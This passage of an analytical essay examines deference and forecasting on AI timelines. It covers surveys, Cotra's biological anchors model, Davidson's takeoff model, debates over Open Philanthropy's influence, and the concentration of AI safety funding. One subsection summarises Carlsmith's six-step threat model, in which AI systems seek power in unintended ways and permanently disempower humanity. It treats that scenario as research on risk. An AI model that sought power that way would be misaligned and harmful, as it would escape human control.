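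The third problem is that nobody knows how many people formed their view independently. Clarke feared that everyone was treating everyone else's timelines as independent impressions when all the knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Evan Gaensbauer replied that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach a certain level of capability. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He questioned a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. Still, the opinions Gaensbauer heard may all have rested on one assessment, and almost nobody he asked could explain the reasoning behind it.

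*Tools for deferring gracefully* accepts that people must defer on most questions, but adds that deference can create a false impression that a question is settled. Clarke advises people to name those they defer to when they state a timeline, and to ask how others arrived at theirs. This takes only a sentence or two, and the civil servant would have learned from it that Nadia and Tom had both consulted the same forecaster.

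### Whom people said they deferred to

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to name the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reports that the 91 respondents most often named themselves (meaning their own independent impressions) and Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer.

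Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario project, came next, along with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Respondents named each of these four at least roughly twice as often as anyone lower down. They therefore named Cotra at least about four times as often as anyone outside the leading group. Clarke published the raw answers but describes the results as ratios and charts, without a table of counts. He also tried giving three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third, which changed the order slightly but left the same people at the top.

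Clarke grouped some of these names into clusters. He put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the *Biological Anchors* report in one, which he labelled Open Philanthropy, and Yudkowsky and MIRI in another. In *AI timelines deference*, which contains the code and charts behind the results, mccaffary explains that people in a cluster had written a report together or had repeatedly expressed similar views in public. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano had therefore named something closer to one source than three, though not exactly one, since each of them could have caught a mistake the others had missed. If the errors of the four sources in that cluster correlated at 0.6, they would be worth only about 1.4 independent sources.

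Kokotajlo is the only person in his cluster, although his views may not be fully independent of Cotra's. One listener recalls him saying in a 2022 talk that his argument for ten-year timelines built on her work. His dates were much earlier than hers, as one would expect if he borrowed her framework and changed the inputs.

The respondents were self-selected, and Clarke doubts that they represent the forums' users, let alone everyone whose decisions depend on AI timelines. Their rankings also don't show how much weight they gave each person, since someone who relies mostly on Cotra and someone who barely prefers her to five others would both have put her first.

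The large number of people who named themselves may also overstate how common independent views were. Clarke had expected fewer, and suggested that people with their own views might have been keener to respond because "it's cool to say you have inside views". A commenter called jtm thought this could affect even anonymous answers, since people may not like to admit to themselves that they have no view of their own. One LessWrong user who took part could not remember whether they had named themselves, but thought they probably had. They said that at the time they had only some confusion, some objections to other people's methods and some intuitions absorbed from the people around them.

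Respondents might also have named people who were themselves deferring to others. Clarke suspects that some of the people named less often deferred to people in the main clusters. Both this and the prestige of having one's own view would make the people named most often look less influential than they were among these 91 respondents. In the wider field, reliance on them could have been higher or lower.

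Someone assessing the evidence could have given Cotra less weight than Clarke's respondents did. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Clarke's results, pointed out that the research group Epoch had given her less, and had given more to the Samotsvety forecasting team and the prediction site Metaculus.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey in 2025 or 2026. In another survey, in February 2026, 59 people in the existential-risk community gave their own forecasts, and the median respondent expected an even chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033. That median doesn't show how many of the 59 had worked out their own date. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum user aog finds views on the subject "suspiciously correlated" and suspects that they spread through social networks and popular writing, but this is only an impression.

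The 2022 ranking is probably out of date. Around the end of 2024, Cotra wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at Redwood Research and at METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. She explained that these engineers understood the conceptual arguments as well as she did and had far more practical experience with the latest systems. Anyone who still deferred to her was therefore partly deferring to them, perhaps without knowing it. Cotra has since joined METR, and according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, she placed third out of 413 participants in a contest to forecast AI developments. A result like that is a better reason to defer to someone than their fame, at least on short-range questions like those in the contest.

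### Whether Yudkowsky's record supports deferring to him

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argued that people should defer less to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. Yudkowsky had just published an essay saying that humanity was virtually certain to die soon. Garfinkel thought the essay had a large effect on readers despite containing no substantial new arguments, and he took this as a sign of how many people deferred to Yudkowsky.

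Garfinkel acknowledged two good reasons to give weight to Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and he had developed many of the original arguments. But Garfinkel also pointed to a series of dramatic predictions by Yudkowsky that he considered overconfident. As a young man, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had also been too confident in the 2000s that AI would improve very suddenly once it approached human level. He concluded that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

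One critic replied that other researchers have no embarrassing predictions on record largely because they have made no big claims, and that anyone working on new problems will have a mixed record. Judging people by their misses, the critic argued, would reward those who say little or repeat a cautious average of other people's opinions. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. By that standard, the critic thought Yudkowsky had done very well, because the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards his views over the previous decade.

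Others objected that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction was no more relevant than a bad school essay. Garfinkel disagreed, because few young people start an organisation and devote years of work to such a belief, and because the prediction closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI.

Garfinkel did correct other parts of his argument. He had called his examples cherry-picked, but he regretted not explaining that he chose them because they came to mind first. He admitted that he had never properly weighed Yudkowsky's misses against his strengths. He narrowed his criticism on sudden progress to the claim that the arguments available in the 2000s had significant gaps. He also considered dropping an example about Yudkowsky's use of theorems on rational choice, after two commenters offered a more charitable reading. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic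 and overconfident predictions.

A list of misses chosen in this way cannot show how often Yudkowsky is wrong, because it leaves out his successes. Comparisons with other forecasters are also disputed. One participant in a later discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, does not find it obvious that Cotra's 2020 forecast, with a median of 2050, has aged worse than Yudkowsky's timelines. But the critic's best evidence, the community's move towards Yudkowsky, supports Yudkowsky's judgement only if people moved because of arguments or events. If they moved because they admired him, the critic is citing deference to Yudkowsky as a reason to defer to him.

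Garfinkel is mainly discussing Yudkowsky's probabilities, while his critic is mainly discussing Yudkowsky's ideas, so they disagree less than they seem to. Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, and the critic accepts that Yudkowsky's confidence needs discounting. A reader could follow both of them by taking Yudkowsky's questions seriously and getting the probabilities elsewhere. Garfinkel thinks the probabilities now matter more, because the field already agrees that AI risk deserves attention, and what people should do depends a good deal on whether the chance that everyone dies soon is 5% or 99%.

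## Reports on timelines, takeoff and power-seeking that became common assumptions

In the early 2020s, people who wanted probabilities from a source other than Yudkowsky would probably have found them at Open Philanthropy, whose staff wrote long public reports on when transformative AI might arrive, how dangerous it would be and how quickly it would take over human work. Other people quoted, taught and rebuilt the numbers from three of these reports. All three include their working, so outsiders can find out what each number depends on, which they can't do with most opinions in the field.

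### Cotra's forecast from biology

Cotra's *Biological Anchors* compares the amount of computation needed to train a transformative AI system with the amount a developer could afford in a given year. In her model, transformative AI arrives when a developer can afford enough computation to train it. Researchers count computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

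Nobody knew how many floating-point operations it would take to train a transformative system, so Cotra looked for comparable quantities in biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains the six she chose.

| Anchor | What sets the size of the training run | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
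| Neural network, short horizon | A model with the brain's processing power that gets feedback quickly | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized model with slower feedback | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same model with very slow feedback | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
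| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The *horizon* is how much data the system must process before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The effect of a change is clear immediately if the system is learning to finish sentences, but may take months to show if it is learning to run a company. Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. The combined median was about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP.

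The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he mainly criticized the draft's "ecumenical" approach, which gives every anchor some weight instead of deciding between them.

The models a developer can afford to train depend on how much companies will spend, how cheap computing becomes, and *algorithmic progress*, the improvements in method that let the same hardware train a better model. Forecasters combine these into *effective compute*, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach some level of ability, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with the new method are worth 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with the old one.

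The model gave transformative AI a roughly 15% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that these figures were close to her overall view at the time, and that she had since moved to earlier dates.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides one route to disaster into six steps. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans with a realistic understanding of what power would do for them. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

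1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
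6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith later more than doubled it.

Open Philanthropy paid outside reviewers to assess the argument and give their own probabilities for its steps. Although they had all read the same report closely, their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from one of the philosophers, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of MIRI. The figure of "about 5%" is therefore one author's estimate and does not represent the field's considered view.

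Yudkowsky calls the report a blatant example of the *multiple stage fallacy*. He means that if you break any event into enough steps and doubt each one a little, the product of the probabilities will be small. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened when they judge the later ones, and a list of steps leaves out every other route to the same end. Caution at each step does lower the result a lot. A reader who raises each of the first five steps by 15 or 20 points, to 80%, 95%, 60%, 80% and 60%, gets 21% instead of 5%. But that is a reason to check each step, which the report makes easy and a bare estimate of 5% or 50% would make impossible.

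### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. Tom Davidson's January 2023 report on takeoff speeds includes it. As effective compute grows, developers can train systems that do a larger share of research tasks. Research then speeds up and produces better algorithms and chips, which raise effective compute further.

Suppose AI can do half the tasks in a research project almost instantly. The same researchers can spend all their time on the other half and finish about twice as fast. If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, they finish about ten times as fast. Research therefore speeds up gradually at first, and dramatically only when little work remains for people. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and his median estimate was about three years.

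Including the feedback moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. But Davidson took his estimate of how much computation such a system would need from Cotra, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains. An outsider who read both reports therefore saw only one independent estimate of the size of the training run.

### Borrowing the framework and borrowing the answer

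Karnofsky brought Cotra's work to a wider audience in 2021, in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. *Holden Karnofsky*, an unsigned online profile, lists the biological anchors first among the supports for the essays' argument. Karnofsky used Cotra's calculation as one input to his own forecast. He kept Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and put the chance at 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. The median in Cotra's report was ten years earlier than his, and he said he could sympathise with someone who put the 2060 figure at 25% or 75%.

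Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework but rejected her answer. He recalls changing each parameter in her spreadsheet to the value he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that a method which can produce 2030 as easily as 2050 only makes an intuition look rigorous. Kokotajlo answered that he had played with the model first and his intuitions shifted afterwards, although he accepts that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Both have a point, since the framework can't produce a reliable date without good inputs, but it did let Kokotajlo say exactly where he disagreed with Cotra.

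Newcomers studied the framework as course material. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains the anchors one at a time and credits a 2022 summary of Cotra's report, so its students get her argument at third hand. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviewed the criticisms of that anchor and proposed an alternative estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about ten hours a week on it for two months as participants in a mentorship programme. The work was careful, but the evolution anchor had a tenth of the weight in Cotra's average, and the parameter that mattered most was not part of it.

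### One weak input

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress and had thought about it less than about any other main component of her model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra knew of one other systematic study, from 2013, but chose not to examine it in detail and relied on Paul Christiano's impression that it showed halving times of 13 to 36 months.

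She then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than the progress Hernandez and Brown had measured in image recognition, because nobody could aim directly at transformative AI. Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many researchers can work towards. She assumed the requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She expected many readers to want to change these numbers, and thought some would change them in the opposite direction.

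Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, returned to the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He uses a comparison that John Crox published in 2025, with Epoch's measurements of what had happened since 2020. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computing, so they had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But algorithms had become about 3 times more efficient each year, while they had assumed about 1.3 times. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while they had expected 3.6-fold.

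A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Getting from GPT-3's 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to the median requirement of 10<sup>35</sup> takes twelve orders of magnitude of growth. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, this takes 12 / log<sub>10</sub>(*g*) years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (as Cotra and Davidson assumed, according to Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
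| 4.7 (the same, with Hernandez and Brown's rate taken at face value) | 18 | 2038 |
| 8.3 (the same, with only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7 (as measured) | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten years between the first row and the last. The second row shows that Cotra would have been only about four years closer if she had simply accepted the one paper she relied on. Most of the error came from what the paper studied. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and the accuracy that Hernandez and Brown used as their yardstick had become easy to reach.

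Unlike this sum, Cotra's model let growth slow as spending approached the limits of the economy, and it capped the total gain from better algorithms. These differences help explain why her median was 2050 and not 2042.

The growth figures are also less certain than they look in a table. Alexander's source appears to be *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which gives roughly 12-fold growth a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original interactive model. In the simplified calculation, those rates give dates of 2031 and 2050 respectively. Algorithmic progress remains hard to measure. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a far higher rate for matching a level of ability that some model has already reached, though, as acknowledged in the discussion of it, dropping two data points noticeably changes the result.

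Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, and he attributes this to faster growth. But *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* also cuts the training requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> to about 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, on the grounds that existing systems could already automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. Growth of four orders of magnitude takes ten years at the old rate and nearly four years at the new one. So the training requirement that Davidson borrowed from Cotra may also have been wrong, by a factor of thousands.

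Alexander also trusts the corrected date because 2030 "matches the current vibes". This is weak support because transformative AI had not arrived when he wrote, so he was checking a forecast against other people's forecasts. Some of those people, including his co-author Kokotajlo, had learned to forecast from Cotra's model.

Critics had noticed the weak input years earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist quoted Cotra's admission and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things, though almost as an aside in an argument about the price of computing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also warned that her results were overconfident because she had entered algorithmic progress as a single value instead of a range. A range would have widened the forecast and given more weight to early dates.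 Without one, the model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as forecasters now expect.

Cotra stated this caveat plainly, but it got lost because it applied to one of four components in a very long document, while the median was a single year that anyone could remember. People who had the spreadsheet could correct the input when better measurements appeared, but those who remembered only "2050" had to wait for someone they trusted to announce a new date.

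### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky thinks the method itself was flawed, not just one parameter. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), he argued that the amount of computation in brains is no useful guide to the amount AI needs. He also expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete, because if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them sooner. By his own summary, he told Cotra that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were clearly false, and that if he had to name a direction, her timelines were too long.

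He also distrusted the number itself. Charles Platt, a science-fiction writer, had observed that people always put strong AI about thirty years away. *Bio Anchors*, Alexander's earlier retelling of the dispute, cites Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction, possibly a joke, that it would arrive by 2023. Open Philanthropy's 2020 report estimated 2052, which was 32 years away. A date that far off can justify a research programme without requiring anyone to change their plans.

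In December 2025 Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and the Oxford effective altruists had held bad views, with median timelines of thirty years or more and a chance of ruin below 10%. He believed that these views had determined funding and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them over saner ones. He recalled its staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were representative, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to be based on roughly those views.

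He then asked people to prove him wrong with evidence that, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had decided where substantial money went or had received the organisation's public backing. He would not be persuaded by evidence that staff had tolerated dissent or had publicly conceded a 10% chance of AI by 2036.

### What the replies show

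Yudkowsky was partly right about what Open Philanthropy's staff believed. A researcher who knew something of Open Philanthropy's internal views, and who had worked at CHAI, a Berkeley centre it funded, agreed that in 2020 one could fairly attribute to it a median timeline of about thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin, but added that this left out a lot of detail. Another respondent said that many staff had shorter medians and higher estimates of risk, and that most of those who worked on AI grants put the risk of takeover above Carlsmith's figure. MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI earlier than Cotra's report forecast.

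The charge against Oxford looks even weaker. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the philosopher Toby Ord described an exercise he ran in 2017 with well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people each drew a curve of their beliefs about when human-level AI would come, without seeing anyone else's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value was 2034, then seventeen years away. The eight had no doubt read much of the same work, and the exercise isn't evidence about grants, since they were researchers, not funders.

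The respondents disagreed with Yudkowsky most directly about money. One had the sense that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky had described. Many staff thought a grant could do the most good in those scenarios, so they would plan for AI in fifteen years even if they expected it in thirty. As evidence, the respondent cited Karnofsky's 2016 essay, which said that the 10% estimate was important to giving AI such high priority. Karnofsky replied that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time asking what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years left.

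Karnofsky also questioned whether good forecasts and good decisions go together as closely as Yudkowsky assumes. An investor can hedge well without predicting a share price. As Karnofsky remembers it, the people with the shortest timelines mostly wanted more money for technical alignment research and less effort on policy. He thinks following their advice would often have been worse, even given how soon he now expects AI. He conceded that it may be fair to call his timelines bad, and that Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth in one exchange between them.

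These are recollections by people with a stake in the answer. Nobody in the discussion listed grants made before November 2022 and showed which forecast had justified each one, which would be stronger evidence than memories. The one funding decision that participants discussed in detail suggests the opposite. According to one participant, Open Philanthropy explained in its write-up of a grant to MIRI that it could have chosen any sum between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, and chose the lowest because of the signal a larger one would send. This shows a funder protecting its reputation, but a funder could be reluctant to endorse MIRI and still plan for early AI.

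Yudkowsky did not accept that planning for early scenarios answered his criticism. He compared Open Philanthropy to an expensively dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces that it has a 10% chance of going down within a week, while someone else is trying to get people into the lifeboats. He argued that the relevant comparison was with what would have happened if the passenger had stayed silent. The respondent who had described the spending asked whether the evidence he had given was then relevant to the claim Yudkowsky wanted contradicted. That evidence seems relevant to Yudkowsky's original claim about who controlled the money, but much less so to his newer claim that Open Philanthropy had done harm by sounding calm.

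His newer claim is about publicity, and it has better support. One participant remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that saying so openly would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. If that memory is accurate, outsiders were hearing a calmer view than some insiders held. The reports also remained prominent. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy (2024) was still recommending a reading list of its own staff's work on AI, including several pieces by Carlsmith and others by Cotra and Davidson.

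Davidson's report is a partial counterexample to Yudkowsky's account. An engineer who worked on it said that the basic model and argument existed by December 2021 and a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT. So Open Philanthropy had paid for a study that pointed to earlier dates and a possible explosion in AI capability at a time when Yudkowsky says it was promoting the opposite. It published the study two months after ChatGPT came out. The researcher from CHAI pointed out that a dysfunctional bureaucracy could hardly notice a change in public mood, reverse its policy and polish a long report in two months, which is a reason to doubt that someone had been holding the study back.

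Participants also argued over whether people who depend on a funder tell it what it wants to hear. Yudkowsky suggested that this was why professional forecasters had been so sceptical about AI. One respondent pointed out that Cotra had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, while in 2022 a group of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on other subjects, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and that of 2050 only $300 million. The respondent argued that forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have moved towards its view, but these were far more sceptical than its own staff. Yudkowsky replied that the funder might have been signalling that it welcomed disagreement only towards later dates and lower risk, but he also said he should shift somewhat towards the simpler explanation that the forecasters were honestly wrong.

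### Whether one wrong number explains it

Alexander judges Cotra's forecast much more favorably than Yudkowsky does. He points out that progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, as she assumed, and that no new paradigm has overturned the trend. The strange anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancelled out, and removing all of them except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. On Astral Codex Ten he concludes that correcting two estimates, or even one, would have produced a forecast that looked prescient six years later. He thinks Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late, but not about why.

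A rejoinder posted on LessWrong in 2026 rejects this defence. Its author accepts that rough estimates often work. Multiplying five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives a result off by a factor of four or five. But this fails if one of the guesses is unrelated to the quantity being estimated. Over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in nematode worms, whose individual nerve cells have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build a mind. The author argues that this should have cast doubt on the process that produced the other anchors, even though the absurd ones cancelled out. An economist's method would be similarly doubtful if her forecast came out sensible because she had given equal weight to the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens.

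The rejoinder also disputes the claim that nothing fundamental changed. From about 2024, developers got large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering, so GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with a much smaller increase in training computation than earlier generations had needed. The author thinks this is close to the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. A commenter called it a one-off gain of about two years, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. The episode probably gives both sides some support, since it was a new source of progress that Cotra's model didn't include, but it wasn't large enough to explain an error of twenty years.

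The author judges Cotra's forecast bad and Yudkowsky's much better, which may be premature. Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, and the participant who doubted that Cotra's forecast had aged worse took 2028 to 2030 as Yudkowsky's implied median. He thought Cotra's forecast would prove more accurate if AI capable of running the world without us arrives after 2037, and that the odds were close to even. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who did not write *Belief Dependence*, pointed out that Cotra had defined transformative AI as something that would raise world economic growth to 20% or 30% a year. He considers a median of about 2050 still reasonable for that, and his own is 2045. Many who call Cotra wrong are judging her by a less demanding event than the one she forecast.

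One of Alexander's readers objected that social pressure might have fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance. The reader argued that a better figure for algorithmic progress wouldn't have given her a median in the early 2030s, because she would have adjusted something else until the result sounded reasonable, without intending to deceive. Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less, because there was only one suitable study of algorithmic progress when Cotra wrote, so she had little room to choose a convenient number. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five reasons for earlier dates, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so she must have had other choices in 2020 that would have moved the date.

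Alexander says that Cotra's smaller errors all pointed the same way as the large one. Social pressure would produce that pattern, but three independent errors would also agree in direction by chance a quarter of the time. It also isn't clear which answer social pressure would have favored. A median of 2050 may have sounded moderate to Cotra's colleagues, but most people who heard it in 2020 would have thought it wildly early.

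## How concentrated the funding is

Open Philanthropy staff's views on AI timelines mattered to other people largely because Open Philanthropy funded so much of the field. Its share of the field's funding depends on which spending is counted. Published figures usually cover only philanthropy and leave out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams.

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding depends heavily on whether company spending is counted. The grant platform Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists about $566 million of AI safety grants for 2025. Coefficient Giving made $409 million of them, or 72%. Glass.ai estimates that four AI companies employ 373 safety staff. If each person cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, counting them would add $373 million and reduce Coefficient's share to 44%. The $1 million is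 a guess, but Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions a year working on safety at the big companies.

The higher figure is more useful to a civil servant who wants to know whether the think tanks advising her are independent of one another, because the companies' safety staff work for firms she may have to regulate. Public money would offset the concentration better than company money does, but the published sums are small. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a pooled fund of over £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, a joint programme run by the research agencies DARPA and NSF offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each.

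The most useful figure for AI strategy would be Coefficient's share of governance funding alone, but it can't be calculated reliably from Coefficient's public grants database. Manifund counts 189 grants there for 2025, worth $324 million, in the fund that holds most of Coefficient's AI work. But Coefficient reports more than 200 grants for technical safety alone that year, worth $157 million, so some of them must be missing from the database or filed elsewhere in it. Subtracting the $157 million from the $324 million leaves $167 million for governance, security, training and everything else in the fund, which is at best a loose upper limit on governance funding.

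The policy grantees Coefficient names include RAND, the Center for New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The closest to AI strategy of the large grants it announced in September 2026 was $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Crox and Alexander used Epoch AI's measurements to correct Cotra's forecast.

### From small grants to a billion dollars

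Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, and in 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project meant to prepare software engineers for careers in the field. That project became the training programme MATS, which started with five fellows and now takes about a hundred at a time.

The available totals for later years cover different kinds of work:

| What the total covers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
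|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, according to an outside overview | $46m | | | |
| Technical safety only | | $46m | $157m | |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |

The 2023 figure comes from a LessWrong post quoted by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The others are Coefficient's own. The second $46 million entry leaves out security and fieldbuilding, so the two matching entries don't show that giving stayed flat.

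Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) applies the $1 billion for 2026 to AI alone and reports biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. It doesn't make clear whether the AI total includes policy grants. Manifund's profile of Coefficient describes the $1 billion more broadly, as money for catastrophic risks, which could include pandemics. Coefficient has also promised a separate sum of about $1 billion, unrelated to AI, to the charities that GiveWell recommends (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

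Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. But the $1 billion for AI, $1 billion for GiveWell and $150 million for biosecurity already exceed that, before counting any money for farm animals. The most likely explanation is that some figures count commitments and others count payments. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work in August, slightly more than in all of 2025, and several of its recent grants run for years. The largest, $160 million, will support Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years.

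### An effective number of funders

Manifund's wider database, Trace, lists more than 800 funders of AI safety, although as *Announcing Trace* explains, it fills some unreported amounts with rough estimates. A count like that says little about concentration, because a donor who gives $10,000 counts for as much as Coefficient. Economists who study competition between firms deal with this by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the squares. Inverting the sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the share of funder *i*, the effective number of funders is

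*N*<sub>eff</sub> = 1 / Σ *s<sub>i</sub>*²

Four equal funders give an effective number of four. One funder with 90% of the money and ten with 1% each give about 1.2.

Manifund's bulletin covers thirteen funders in enough detail to make the calculation:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Forecast by its staff |
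| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m | Estimate, with no grant list yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a hiring page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit that includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | $100m | Fundraising target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45m | Expected size of its first round |
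| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate, with awards not yet announced |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | $11m | Extrapolated from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not known | $10m | Estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Extrapolated from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Estimate |
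| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

For 2025, Coefficient's share is 72%, which gives 0.52 when squared. The squares of the other seven shares add up to 0.02, so the effective number is 1 / 0.54, or about 1.85. On the 2026 figures, Coefficient's share falls to 54% and the effective number rises to 3.0, even though Coefficient more than doubles its giving.

The 2025 result is fairly robust. Part of Coefficient's $409 million comes from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, but using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million changes the share only to 69% and the effective number only to 2.0. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which raised and spent more than $30 million in its first eighteen months, and omits the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7 million. Adding both sums in full to the original table gives an effective number of 2.1.

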